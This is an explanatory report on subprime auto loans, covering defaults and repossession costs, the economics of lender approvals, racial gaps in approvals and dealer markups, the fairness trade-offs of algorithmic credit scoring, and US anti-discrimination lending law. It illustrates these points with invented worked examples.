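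In their 2015 report, Smart and Klein found that better transit had no clear effect on family income. People in the neighborhoods with the best transit in their region had 60% higher odds of becoming unemployed than people in neighborhoods without any transit. Transit is unlikely to be the cause, because the best service tends to be in dense inner-city neighborhoods, where residents may face worse schools and more discrimination by employers. Differences like these also make the evidence on cars hard to interpret, although here they make transit look harmful.

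Their later article found that very good transit can provide the same benefits as a car, but only about 5% of Americans, and 8% of poor Americans, have access to it. Smart's slides show that where transit falls short of that level, better service raises the earnings of people without cars only slightly. A few extra buses may therefore not help most carless workers much, although routes designed around particular jobs might help more. Starting in the late 1990s, the federal Job Access and Reverse Commute program paid for services to connect low-income workers with suburban employers. Evaluations were mixed, according to Smart and Klein, but a 2013 cost-benefit analysis found that riders' higher incomes and taxpayers' savings outweighed the costs.

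Streetsblog, a news site that favors transit and cycling, argues in *The Problem With Prescribing “Access to Cars” in the Fight Against Poverty* that helping one poor family buy a car makes life harder for people who still cannot afford to drive. It says each extra car slows down the buses, and each extra parking space pushes buildings farther apart.

The argument is sound in principle, but cheaper subprime loans would probably have only a small effect. Most households already drive, so the additional cars would be a tiny share of traffic. Blumenberg and Pierce also object that it would be unfair for poor families, who use cars the least, to bear the burden of reducing congestion and pollution.

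### One person's gain and another's lost job

If a worker with a new car gets a warehouse job that would otherwise have gone to someone else, her income goes up, but total employment may stay the same. None of the studies above measures this displacement. In the Brazilian study, the average group had 284 members from 153 municipalities, so winners rarely competed with other members for jobs. That makes the comparison more reliable, but it also means the study would not detect a loss to someone outside the group who would otherwise have been hired.

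Cars could still raise total employment if some jobs stay empty because nobody nearby can reach them. They could also raise total pay by letting people take jobs that suit them better, even if the number of jobs did not change. Van Doornik and colleagues cite Marinescu and Rathelot (2018), who estimated that the distance between job seekers and vacancies accounts for only 5.3% of unemployment in the United States, because most job seekers already live fairly close to openings. But they also cite Heise and Porzio (2022), who concluded that removing geographical barriers in Germany would make the economy more productive.

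The American estimate covers all job seekers, most of whom presumably have a car. A vacancy eight miles away is close for them but may be out of reach for someone who depends on a bus that stops running at 7 p.m. Distance could therefore matter a lot to carless workers while explaining little of national unemployment. If so, some of the jobs carless workers gained by getting a car would otherwise have gone to other applicants, especially in a recession, when many people compete for each opening. When employers are short of workers, someone who gets a car is more likely to fill a job that would have stayed vacant.

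## When does wider lending leave borrowers worse off?

A car helps someone get to work only while she has it, and many subprime borrowers lose theirs. A borrower who defaults can end up with no car, a large debt and a worse credit record than before. If better prediction leads lenders to approve more people, this will happen to some of the new borrowers.

### One failed loan

Suppose the care worker makes 18 payments on her $15,000 loan at 19.1%, then misses three in a row because her agency cuts her hours. She has paid $8,020, including her $1,000 down payment, but she still owes $11,880 because more than half of her monthly payments went to interest.

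The lender can now send an agent to take the car. It doesn't have to go to court first, so a borrower who thinks the lender has made a mistake usually has to sue to get the car back, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Repo Madness* (2022). Some state laws forbid the agent to threaten the borrower or take the car from a closed garage without permission, according to advice from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

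She may be able to get the car back by catching up on her payments and covering the lender's costs. Borrowers recovered 25% of the cars that lenders repossessed in December 2019 and 34% of those repossessed in December 2021, when used cars were worth more. These figures come from the bureau's data, quoted in CURepossession's *CFPB Issues First Detailed Repossession Data Report*. But the care worker has just missed three payments and is unlikely to have almost $2,000 to spare. The lender sells the car at auction, and her account looks like this:

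| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Balance after 18 payments | $11,880 |
| Three months' interest and late fees | +$640 |
| Repossession, storage and auction costs | +$700 |
| Auction price | −$4,800 |
| Deficiency | $8,420 |

She has no car and owes more than she has paid so far. The fees and auction price are invented, but the price is about 38% of her debt. That is in line with what the rating agency Fitch reported for subprime loans in July 2026, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fitch watches tax-refund boost on securitizations fade during half of the year* (2026). Her deficiency is not unusually large either. The CFPB found that borrowers who still owed money after a repossession in December 2022 owed an average of more than $11,000.

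Lenders often add to the borrower's bill by hiring middlemen, known as forwarders, to arrange the repossession. The CFPB's *Repossession in Auto Finance* (2025) reports that lenders used forwarders about two-thirds of the time by late 2022, and that borrowers' average costs were higher when they did.

The lender can keep pursuing her for the $8,420, and may be able to take part of her wages. Even with no further interest, paying it off at $100 a month would take her seven years. According to Experian's *How Does a Repossession Affect Your Credit?*, the repossession also stays on her credit report for seven years after the first missed payment. Her next car loan will therefore probably cost more, if she can get one.

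A borrower whose car is repossessed may also lose her job. Comparing borrowers who lost their cars with those who kept them would not show how often repossession causes this, because losing work is also a common reason for missing payments. There seems to be no good causal study of the question. A lender could help to answer it by giving extra time to a randomly chosen group of late borrowers but not to the rest, then comparing what share of each group was still working a year later.

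### Late payments and repossessions in 2026

Subprime borrowers are behind on their auto loans at close to record rates. Among loans that lenders have packaged into bonds, Fitch tracks the share of borrowers with credit scores of 640 or lower who are at least 60 days late (Money, *Late Car Payments Are Piling Up at Record Levels*). That share reached 6.65% in October 2025, the highest since the data began in 1994 (Bloomberg, *Auto Loan Delinquencies Hit Record for Riskiest Borrowers*, 2025).

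Fitch has since revised its index and recalculated the past figures, so the new numbers are not comparable with that record. On the new index, the rate was 5.80% in June 2026, up from 5.60% a year earlier, and it rose to 6.13% in July. Fitch expects subprime loans to do worse in the second half of 2026 than they did in 2025.

Among all borrowers, 5.5% of auto debt was at least 90 days late in the second quarter of 2026, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Serious Delinquencies Edge Lower While Mortgage Transitions Rise* (2026). The New York Fed (2026) reports that the share of auto debt newly becoming that late was 3.00%, up from 2.93% a year earlier. Derby reported that more auto debt entered the early stages of delinquency in the third quarter.

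Delinquency rates can rise even when no more people are falling behind than before. Cheney, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Do Recent Auto Loan Delinquency Rates Overstate Borrower Distress?*, found that the rate at which subprime borrowers first became 60 days late had been fairly steady since late 2022. Most of the increase in the delinquency rate came from borrowers staying behind longer before they caught up or the lender gave up on the loan.

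One likely reason is that lenders grant more extensions, which typically move missed payments to the end of the loan. About 3.5% of subprime loans bundled into bonds received one in 2025, up roughly a percentage point from three years earlier. An extension may let the borrower keep the car, or it may only delay repossession while interest builds up. The share of borrowers who had caught up and then fallen behind again was about 50% higher than before 2020.

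More than 62% of the auto loans now in default date from 2021 to 2023, when cars were expensive and borrowers took on more debt relative to their incomes. Automated underwriting also performed poorly during part of this period. Cheney and colleagues cite an estimate that higher monthly payments, mainly due to car prices rather than interest rates, explain about 40% of the rise in delinquency between 2019 and 2022. New and used cars both still cost about 41% more than before the pandemic, according to an economist quoted in Marketplace's *Rising auto loan delinquencies reflect the K-shaped economy* (2026).

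Longer loans also make default more expensive for borrowers. The Century Foundation found that 14.7% of new auto loans at the end of 2025 ran for seven years or more, about twice the share in early 2018. A seven-year loan would cut the care worker's payment from $390 to $325. But if she stopped paying after the same 18 months, her deficiency would be about $1,400 larger.

Repossessions have also risen. The research company Cox Automotive estimates that lenders took 1.73 million cars in 2024, 43% more than in 2022 and the most since 2009, according to Moneywise's *Car repossessions went up 43% over two years*. A widely quoted figure of 3 million for 2025 is a projection based on an expected 10.5 million repossession orders and the share that usually succeed, according to MotorBiscuit (2025). Lenders often cancel an order or cannot find the car. They completed 27% of orders in 2022, down from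 38% in 2019, according to Orrick's *CFPB discusses repossessions in auto finance* (2025).

### Lending against income

Selling the car rarely covers the debt, partly because subprime loans are so large relative to the car's value. *Collateral Damage* (Garmaise, Jansen and Winegar, 2025) studied 326,629 loans that one subprime lender made between 1992 and 2021. The average loan was 129% of the car's wholesale value. On the 76,638 defaulted loans with full records, the lender recovered an average of $3,483 from the car and $1,171 from the borrower.

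A lender will lend more than a car is worth only if it expects to collect from the borrower's income. Garmaise and colleagues tested whether poorer borrowers depend more on this kind of lending than better-off ones. The two groups buy different cars, which would make a direct comparison inconclusive, so the researchers studied what happened when carmakers discontinued 208 models and eight whole brands, such as Oldsmobile.

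When a manufacturer announces the end of a brand, as General Motors did with Oldsmobile, the used cars themselves don't change, but parts and repairs may become harder to get. Discontinued cars lost value about 1.2 percentage points a year faster than before, and more of their buyers had very low incomes. Lenders to these buyers lent a slightly larger share of the car's value, by 1.4 percentage points, even though buyers also put down $79 more. If the lenders had relied mainly on the car as collateral, they should have lent a smaller share.

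A cheaper car can come with both a larger down payment and a larger loan relative to its value, because dealers add about the same dollar profit to cheap and expensive cars. Suppose a car worth $13,500 sells for $15,000 with $500 down. The loan is 107% of the car's value. If a car worth $11,500 sells for $13,000 with $600 down, the loan is 108% of its value.

The study concludes that lower-income borrowers rely more on lending against their income than on lending against the car's value. Defaults on discontinued cars support this, since those borrowers personally repaid about 1.8 percentage points more of what they owed. But the effects are small, and the conclusion depends on a theoretical model of how lenders behave. The lender's customers had a median income of only $3,963 a month, so the comparison is mostly between poor borrowers and somewhat less poor ones.

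If the conclusion is right, tools that confirm or track income should help poor borrowers most. This fits the jump in approvals when lenders could instantly verify applicants' jobs. The conclusion also implies that lenders will often try to collect from the borrower's pay once the car is gone.

### When the lender gains and the borrower loses

A lender can make money even if many of its borrowers default. Suppose it makes 100 loans like the care worker's, and 30 fail in the same way as hers. With the 8% funding and operating cost assumed earlier, the lender makes about $4,200 in present value on each borrower who repays. It loses about $3,900 on each who defaults, if it collects $1,171 from her after the sale. Its total profit is about $177,000. More generally, the highest default risk it can accept is

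gain if the borrower repays ÷ (gain if she repays + loss if she defaults)

which is about 52%. The same formula applies to the borrower, but her gains and losses are different. Here are two invented borrowers alongside the lender:

| | Gain if she repays | Loss if she defaults | Highest acceptable default risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | $4,200 | $3,900 | 52% |
| Borrower who can take a bus to work | $4,000 | $8,000 | 33% |
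| Borrower with a job offer no bus reaches | $15,000 | $8,000 | 65% |

If both borrowers have a 45% chance of default, the lender will approve both, although the first would on average be better off without the loan. If both have a 60% chance, it will refuse both, although the second has good reason to take the risk. A higher interest rate makes this mismatch worse for the first borrower, because the lender can accept more defaults while she gains less from repaying.

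Default is also an imperfect measure of harm. The care worker had her car for about 21 months. If she repaid only $1,171 of her deficiency, she would have spent about $9,200 on the car, or about $440 for each month she had it, before fuel and insurance. If the car let her earn much more than that, she could have been better off with the loan, even though she lost the car.

Investors in subprime auto bonds can do well when many borrowers default, as long as they expected the losses. Losses on the loans in these bonds were running at 8.80% a year in March 2026, but Fitch expected to upgrade junior bonds in most deals because losses were within its original forecasts, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fitch: Stress in subprime surfaces through auto ABS trends*.

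In *Driven to Default*, a report for the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, Witte and Mikkilineni argue that some lenders knowingly make loans that will fail. They cite a lawsuit accusing Credit Acceptance, a large subprime lender, of making loans it knew borrowers could not repay. They also claim that buy-here-pay-here dealers profit from defaults by repeatedly repossessing and reselling the same car.

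This can be profitable because the dealer's markup is part of the loan. Suppose a dealer buys a car for $5,000 and sells it for $9,500, with $500 down and a $9,000 loan at 30%. The buyer defaults after nine monthly payments of $382. The dealer has collected about $3,940, including the down payment, and takes back a car worth perhaps $3,500, so it has made about $2,440 before operating costs.

A dealer that can profit from a failed loan has less reason to avoid one, but that does not mean it prefers defaults. The used-car company that adopted credit scoring both sold the cars and made the loans. It earned more from a risky buyer who repaid than from one who defaulted, and its profits rose when it turned risky buyers away.

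### Predicting strain as well as default

A model that served borrowers would have to predict whether the payments leave them enough money for their other expenses. Someone who makes all 60 payments by skipping meals or falling behind on rent counts as a success in the lender's data. The chief lending officer of an Illinois bank told Marketplace that by the time customers fall behind on a car loan, they have probably used up their savings and run their credit cards to the limit.

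The Century Foundation found that from early 2018 to late 2025, credit card balances grew by 31% among middle-income people with auto loans and 17% among those without. The gap suggests that lenders could look for strain in a borrower's other accounts before she misses a car payment. It doesn't show that auto loans caused the extra debt, since people who have them may differ in other ways.

Bank records would allow a more direct test. A lender could take the care worker's last 12 months of transactions, subtract $390 a month for the loan and a realistic amount for insurance and fuel, and count how often she would have run out of money. It could also use the results to estimate how likely she is to face a repair bill she cannot pay. Predicting how much she would gain from the car would be harder, because the lender would need to know what jobs she could reach without it.

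No commercial lender seems to have published evidence that it uses such a model. Subprime lenders adjust loan terms based on how well a borrower's income covers the payment, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Discontinued Car Models, Often Sold to Lower-Income People, Carry a Magnified Risk*, but that mainly protects the lender. The nonprofit that checks whether its clients' budgets cover insurance and fuel comes closer to using one, although its staff make the decisions, not a model. A commercial lender has little reason to pay for predictions of financial strain that doesn't lead to default, because a borrower who struggles but always pays is profitable.

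### Refusing people also does harm

A cautious lender protects people who would have defaulted but turns away others who would have repaid. Garmaise and colleagues warn that limiting poor people's access to car loans could harm them in many ways. If a lender refuses 100 applicants who each have a 30% chance of default, it spares about 30 people a failed loan and denies about 70 a successful one. Refusal leaves the applicants better off as a group only if a failed loan does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a successful one does good.

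The used-car company's scoring system, by contrast, kept about ten future defaulters from buying for every three people who would have repaid. Turning these people away therefore did more harm than good only if a repaid loan helped a borrower over three times as much as a default hurt one. Both calculations assume that people who are refused go without a car, but some will instead borrow from a more expensive dealer, where they may be more likely to default.

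A lender can also reduce the harm by lending less. If the care worker borrowed $8,000 for a cheaper car at the same rate, her payment would be $208 instead of $390, and she would be less likely to default. If she still stopped paying after 18 months, and the auction recovered the same share of her debt, she would owe about $4,800 instead of $8,420. However, a cheaper car is more likely to break down.

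## Can algorithmic scoring widen access without new discrimination?

Black and Hispanic car buyers get fewer loans and pay higher interest rates than White buyers with similar finances. People made many of these lending decisions, so a model that applies one rule to everyone might narrow the gap. But a model can treat racial groups differently even when race isn't an input, and its predictions may be less accurate for people with little credit history.

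### Decisions made by people

Discrimination in auto lending is hard to measure because auto lenders do not record applicants' race. Mortgage lenders do, so Butler, Mayer and Weston (2023), in *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market*, linked mortgage records to the credit records of the same people. Their 2021 draft, *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market*, describes matching mortgages on six details, including the year, the amount and the neighborhood, which let them follow the auto borrowing of about 79,000 people a year from 2005 to 2017.

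Black and Hispanic applicants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to get an auto loan than White applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit scores. Lowering an applicant's credit score by 26 points would have had about the same effect. The gap was 2.4 percentage points among subprime applicants. By one estimate, more than 80,000 Black and Hispanic people a year go without a loan they would have received if they were White.

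Those who did get a loan paid interest rates 0.70 percentage points higher than similar White borrowers, which cost them an average of $410 in present value. This result comes from 25,697 loans made between 2011 and 2017.

The credit records show whether an applicant opened an auto loan that year, but not whether a lender refused one. Some applicants without a loan may have turned down an offer or given up early. However, among applicants who ended up without a loan, Black and Hispanic applicants had applied slightly more often than White applicants, so they do not seem to have tried less hard.

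A bigger worry is that lenders saw something about these applicants that the researchers could not. The approval gap would have looked three times as large without data on credit quality, so omitting another measure of risk could matter too. To check this, Butler and colleagues looked at credit card companies, which mostly automate their decisions. In the same year, those companies gave Black and Hispanic auto loan applicants as much new credit as White ones. The auto approval gap was also about three times as large in the states where people most often searched Google for racial slurs. Both results suggest that bias explains at least part of the gap, although the comparison with credit cards is inexact because card companies don't consider the car or the down payment.

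Everyone in the study had a mortgage at some point, so they were better off than most low-income car buyers. The data also leave out most loans from buy-here-pay-here dealers. Since the approval gap was larger among subprime applicants, it may be even larger among people like the care worker.

The racial gap in auto loan interest rates narrowed without any new technology after the CFPB warned lenders in 2013 that it would hold them responsible for discriminatory rates on loans arranged by dealers. The gap fell from 0.84 percentage points to 0.35, mostly in counties where finance companies did a lot of the lending. Black and Hispanic applicants did not find it harder to get loans afterward, which suggests that lenders had not needed the extra interest to make those loans worthwhile.

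### Testing for bias with default rates

If lenders hold Black applicants to a higher standard, the riskiest Black applicants they approve will be safer than the riskiest White ones. Economists look for this difference with an outcome test, which compares default rates between groups. Butler and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic subprime borrowers were 2.3 percentage points less likely to default than White subprime borrowers who otherwise looked the same. They found no clear difference among prime borrowers or in the full sample.

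The outcome test should compare borrowers who were barely approved, but loan records do not identify them, so researchers compare averages for all approved borrowers instead. This can be misleading. Suppose a lender accepts White applicants with up to a 25% chance of default but Black applicants only up to 15%. The table shows 100 approved borrowers from each group.

| Chance of default | White borrowers | Black borrowers |
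|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 30 |
| 15% | 10 | 70 |
| 25% | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 8% | 12% |

A lender can be stricter with Black applicants and still see higher default among its Black borrowers if fewer of them are in the safest class. Average default rates can therefore hide discrimination. Butler and colleagues argue that this strengthens their result, since they found lower default among Black and Hispanic borrowers even though those borrowers had weaker finances overall.

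That reasoning is plausible but not conclusive. An average could also mislead in the other direction if, for example, the Black and Hispanic subprime borrowers in this sample were unusually careful, having managed to get a mortgage on their own. The default test also used only some of the 25,697 loans, and subprime borrowers were a minority of those. The test is better evidence of bias than the gaps in approvals and rates alone, but it is worth repeating on people who rent.

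### Racial gaps in dealer markups

Some of the difference in interest rates arises because dealers can add a markup to the lender's rate. Jonathan Lanning's *Evidence of Racial Discrimination in the $1.4 Trillion Auto Loan Market* (Chicago Fed, 2023) summarizes his study of millions of dealer-arranged loans from 2008 to 2013. On average, Black borrowers paid markups 0.21 percentage points higher than White borrowers did. The gap was 0.18 points for Hispanic borrowers and 0.11 for Asian borrowers.

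The most common markup was zero for White borrowers and two percentage points, usually the maximum, for Black borrowers. A two-point markup cost nearly $1,400 over a typical loan. On average, Black borrowers' markups were 0.40 points higher than White borrowers' in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee, but slightly lower on the Pacific coast.

Lanning found that Black and White customers paid almost the same price for the same car, so weaker bargaining does not seem to explain the difference in their loan markups. Credit scores and the details of the sale did not explain it either.

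The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a lenders' trade group, disputes these findings in *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023). It points out that Lanning had to guess each borrower's race from their surname and address, and it wants closer controls for local markets. It cites a study it commissioned of nearly 4.3 million loans, which concluded that such factors largely explain the variation in markups. But AFSA also recommends leaving out loans with no markup. White borrowers were more likely to get those loans, so leaving them out would remove part of the gap that Lanning was trying to measure. (AFSA also misreports Lanning's 0.21 points as 2.1.)

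The markup gap is much smaller than the 0.70-point gap in total interest rates, and the two studies cover different borrowers, so it is unclear how much of the total gap comes from dealers. For subprime borrowers the share may be small, because lenders often limit or forbid markups on their loans. But where dealers can add a markup, a fairer lending model will not stop them from charging some customers a larger one than others.

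### What changes when a model decides

Replacing people with a model seems to help more with approvals than with prices. Auto Finance News reports that two US senators, in a letter to regulators, cited research that found algorithmic lenders were less likely to reject borrowers of color. But those lenders still charged minority borrowers 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points more, about the same premium as traditional lenders. The research was on mortgages, which are large enough for that premium to matter. On the care worker's loan, it would cost less than a dollar a month.

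A more flexible model can also change the interest rate each borrower pays. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used American mortgage records to compare traditional default models with machine learning. The machine-learning models lowered the estimated default risk for a smaller share of Black and Hispanic borrowers than of other borrowers. In a simulated market that used these models, the gap in interest rates between groups grew. Yet more people from disadvantaged groups would get a mortgage, according to the researchers' summary for VoxEU.

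Fuster and colleagues consider two ways a flexible model could have these effects. It may find real patterns that a simpler model misses, such as a late payment mattering more for someone with high debts. Or it may infer a borrower's race from other data and use that group's average default rate.

Ordinary credit data contain many clues to a borrower's race. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2020, among people who had any credit by the age of 20, 56% of Black people had started with a student loan, compared with 33% of White people. If that group had equal numbers of Black and White people, someone who started with a student loan would have a 63% chance of being Black. This is a weak clue, but a model with hundreds of inputs can combine many such clues.

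Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the increase in the rate gap to the new model's flexibility rather than to its ability to infer race. If that also holds for auto loans, most of the increase would remain even if the model couldn't infer race. Some Black and Hispanic borrowers would still pay more because the model found real differences in risk that the old one had missed.

Bowen, Price and colleagues gave real mortgage applications to several large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and changed only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher rates for Black applicants, especially those with low scores, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. According to the headline, these disparities can be eliminated. The experiment is a warning to any lender that lets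 a chatbot read applications, but a standard credit model never receives the applicant's race.

### Less accurate scores for people with thin files

A model can also harm a group by predicting its members' repayment less accurately. Blattner and Nelson (2021) examined this in *How Costly is Noise?*, using TransUnion records on 50 million people linked to marketing data on their race and income. To learn about people whom mortgage lenders had refused, they looked at how those people repaid other debts, such as car loans.

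Credit scores were about 7% less accurate, measured by AUC, for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and about 9% less accurate for low-income applicants. If a score had an AUC of 0.85 for other applicants, a 7% gap would mean an AUC of 0.79 for minority applicants. With a second method, based on a model of how lenders make decisions, the estimated gaps were 5% for minority applicants and 10% for low-income applicants.

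A better algorithm would not close the gaps in accuracy between groups. Blattner and Nelson fitted separate models for each group, using both traditional methods and machine learning with hundreds of inputs, and the accuracy gap hardly changed. About half of it came from the contents of the credit files. Minority and low-income applicants had fewer accounts, shorter histories and more past defaults, which made their repayment harder to predict.

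An invented example shows how this can keep safe borrowers from getting loans. Two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 70 are safe, with a 5% chance of default, and 30 are risky, with a 35% chance. The lender approves everyone who looks safe, provided their average chance of default is at most 10%.

| | Full credit files | Thin credit files |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people the model classifies correctly | 90% | 60% |
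| Safe people who look safe | 63 | 42 |
| Risky people who look safe | 3 | 12 |
| Average risk of those who look safe | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Approved | 66 | 0 |

The two groups are equally risky, but the lender approves two-thirds of one and nobody from the other, whose members have thin files. The lender rejects the 70 safe people in the thin-file group because too many risky people have files that look like theirs.

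Blattner and Nelson estimate that making credit scores equally accurate across groups would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half. Almost half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whose actual risk already justified approval. The estimate does not apply directly to auto loans, because auto lenders have other information, such as the down payment, and accept much riskier borrowers.

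According to Stanford's account of the study, Blattner suggests that lenders get better information by approving some applicants with fairly low scores and seeing who repays.

### Scores can favor a group and still fail its best borrowers

Bakker and colleagues linked credit records to census and tax records for more than 25 million Americans. They found that credit scores were biased in opposite directions under two definitions of fairness.

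The first definition is calibration within each group. People with the same score should be equally likely to default, whatever group they belong to:

P(default | score, group A) = P(default | score, group B)

Credit scores do not meet this standard. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on some debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of White people. At the same score, 54% of people whose parents were in the poorest fifth by income fell behind, compared with 43% of those whose parents were in the richest fifth. By this standard, scores are too high for Black people and people from poor families.

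The second definition is balance. People who go on to repay should have received the same average score in both groups:

average score of repayers in group A = average score of repayers in group B

Scores do not meet this standard either. Among people who did not fall 90 days behind over the next four years, Black people scored about 70 points lower than White people, and people from the poorest families scored more than 70 points lower than those from the richest. By this standard, scores are too harsh on the same groups. The gaps were much smaller, 12 or 13 points, among people with no late payment on record from 1997 to 2020.

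Both can be true because the groups contain different shares of risky borrowers. Suppose a model sorts two groups of 1,000 people into low-risk and high-risk classes, and the lender refuses the high-risk class. In both groups, 10% of the low-risk class and 40% of the high-risk class default, so the model is perfectly calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk borrowers | 800 | 500 |
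| High-risk borrowers | 200 | 500 |
| People who would repay | 840 | 750 |
| Of those, refused | 120 | 300 |
| Share of repayers refused | 14% | 40% |

Among people who would have repaid, those in group B are almost three times as likely to be turned away as those in group A, even though the model treats equally risky people alike. Repayers in group B also have a higher average predicted risk, at 22% compared with 14%.

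To lower group B's 40% to 14%, the lender would have to approve about 320 of group B's high-risk members while still refusing all of group A's. About 190 of those approved would repay, but 130 would default.

No model can satisfy both definitions when the groups default at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly. Bakker and colleagues cite a 2016 proof of this by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and conclude that the only full remedy is to remove the difference in repayment. Much of that difference appeared by age 25. More than a decade of income data explained only 30% of the racial gap in repayment and about 40% of the gap by parents' income, so adding income to a credit model would probably leave most of the difference in place.

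These results may be compatible with the lower default rate that Butler and colleagues found among Black and Hispanic subprime car buyers. Bakker and colleagues counted missed payments on every kind of debt, and at age 25 very few of those were on car loans. Butler and colleagues studied homeowners who had already passed a lender's screening, and adjusted for much more than the credit score. If lenders were stricter with Black applicants, the ones they approved would be safer than their scores implied. Black people could then default more often than White people with the same score overall, but less often among those who get a car loan.

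### Better prediction can help or hurt the riskier group

Now suppose a better model splits the high-risk class in two. Half of its members have a 20% chance of default and the other half have a 60% chance. The lender approves the first half and refuses the second. The effect on group B depends on how the lender treated the class before.

| Lender's old policy | Group A repayers refused: before → after | Group B repayers refused: before → after |
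|---|---|---|
| Refused the whole high-risk class | 14% → 5% | 40% → 13% |
| Approved everyone | 0% → 5% | 0% → 13% |

If the lender used to refuse the whole class, both groups gain, group B gains more, and the gap between them shrinks by two-thirds. If the lender used to approve everyone, group B loses more, and under the new model the lender denies loans to 100 members of group B who would have repaid and 150 who would have defaulted.

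A better model is more likely to widen access at a cautious bank than at a dealer that already lends to nearly everyone. Lenders that began verifying applicants' jobs had been refusing most people with low scores, while the used-car company that adopted credit scoring had been selling to almost anyone with a down payment.

Bakker and colleagues calculate that adding the predictive information in race to credit scores would widen the average gap between Black and White people from 100 points to about 130. Blattner and Nelson expect more accurate scores to raise minority approvals. These findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of information. Adding race would lower the scores of safe and risky Black borrowers alike. A fuller credit file would distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones, so more people could clear the lender's cut-off even if the group's average score did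 not rise.

### Choosing a fairness measure

A lender that wants a fair model must choose a definition of fairness. *Equal opportunity* requires lenders to approve the same share of repayers in each group. *Statistical parity* requires them to approve the same share of all applicants in each group, whatever their risk. In the example, the relevant comparison is 14% with 40% under equal opportunity, and approval rates of 80% and 50% under statistical parity.

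The choice of fairness measure can change which model looks best. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) tested several models on mortgage data. A logistic regression and a model that compares each applicant with the most similar past ones did relatively well on equal opportunity, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a large racial gap in one type of error. A lender could pick whichever measure favors the model it already wants to use, so reporting several is more informative.

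*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) also points out that a model can approve two groups at equal rates, and so meet statistical parity, but require much more improvement from refused applicants in one group than in the other. Suppose a lender refuses half of each group. Most of those refused in the first group could qualify with another $200 down, while those in the second would need another $1,500. For low-income buyers short of cash, needing another $1,500 makes the refusal close to permanent.

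### Inputs that stand in for race or poverty

Some data predict default mainly because they reveal which group a borrower belongs to. License-plate scans may be an example. *Discrimination on Wheels* (McConlogue, 2022) describes Digital Recognition Network, a company owned by Motorola Solutions that has more than nine billion scans. Repossession crews collect them with vehicle-mounted cameras that record the plate, time and place of every car they pass. The company uses the scans to help crews find cars, and also markets them to auto lenders and insurers as a way to judge risk.

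McConlogue objects to how the crews collect the data and to what lenders might infer from it. Crews have a financial reason to drive through neighborhoods where they expect to find people behind on their loans, so they probably scan cars in poor and minority areas more often. A lender that treats time spent in those areas as a sign of risk would revive redlining, the old practice of denying loans to whole neighborhoods, many of them Black. When the care worker trades in her sedan, she might look risky just because her clients live in poor neighborhoods.

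Little public evidence shows how lenders use the scans. McConlogue notes that most confirmed cases of lopsided monitoring involve the police, because private companies do not have to disclose their data. The scans may also have legitimate uses, such as detecting fraud.

A lender can't justify using an input just because it predicts default. Suppose members of one group default 25% of the time and members of another 10%, regardless of where they drive. The first group owns two-thirds of the cars that crews frequently scan and one-third of other cars. Owners of frequently scanned cars will then default 20% of the time and other owners 15%. The scans would make a model more accurate, but only because they are correlated with group membership. They would not help a lender tell safe borrowers from risky ones within either group.

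A lender can test for this by checking whether an input still predicts default among people of the same race. Since auto lenders do not know applicants' race, they would have to estimate it from names and addresses, as Lanning did, and accept some errors.

Stand-ins for poverty are more difficult to deal with because being poor makes it harder to repay. An applicant with frequent overdrafts is more likely to have a low income, but is also less able to absorb a $900 repair bill. Deleting every input related to income would leave a lender with very little information for predicting repayment.

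Removing one suspect input may not make a scoring model much fairer. In the lending data used by *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026), loan purpose influenced the models' predictions most. Dropping it improved fairness more than dropping any other input, but made the models noticeably less accurate and left a statistically significant disparity between groups.

### The cost of leaving data out

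Supporters of using broader data argue that excluding it hurts the people lenders know least about. As McConlogue describes the argument, more information about individuals could let lenders stop relying on crude generalizations, and so help more people from marginalized groups get cars. McConlogue rejects this argument in the case of license plates.

The argument is much stronger for some kinds of data than for others. In the thin-file example, the lender approved nobody because it could not pick out the 70 safe applicants. If pay records raised the model's accuracy from 60% to 90%, the lender would approve 66 people. Under a ban on pay records, it would reject all 66. The ban would barely affect someone with a long credit history, since the lender could judge them without the records.

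Changing what credit reports include has also had mixed results. Bakker and colleagues cite studies of reforms that removed negative information from credit reports or added more kinds of payments. These reforms increased access to credit overall but left large racial gaps in risk and loan terms.

McConlogue would ban the commercial use of plate scans, remove location from decisions about auto loans and require lenders to accept more risk. The first two would probably do borrowers little harm if pay and bank records can predict repayment better. The third is more dangerous for the people it is meant to help, because those who defaulted on the additional loans would lose their cars.

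Useful data can still favor people who are already better off, as employment records from large companies and Upstart's education data probably do. A lender that adds such data should check who gains. If nearly all the new approvals go to graduates and employees of big companies, the model may be more accurate on average while thin-file applicants with informal jobs are no better off.

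## What does the law require of lenders that use these models?

American lenders may not treat car buyers differently because of race and certain other characteristics, and they must explain their decision to many of the people they refuse. Until July 2026, federal rules also allowed borrowers to challenge a model that unintentionally disadvantaged a protected group. The federal government has dropped that protection, so a lender's duties depend more on where its borrowers live.

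### Intent and effect

The main federal law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the CFPB applies through Regulation B. The act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because someone receives public assistance. The public assistance rule matters for low-income buyers when a model uses bank records, which can show benefit payments. A lender may not discount that income just because it comes from the government. But a lender may refuse someone for earning too little, since income is not a protected characteristic.

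Adding a percentage point to every Black applicant's interest rate is disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination. A neutral rule has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the lender's intent. An example is requiring all applicants to have spent two years with the same employer, if this excludes far more Black applicants than White ones.

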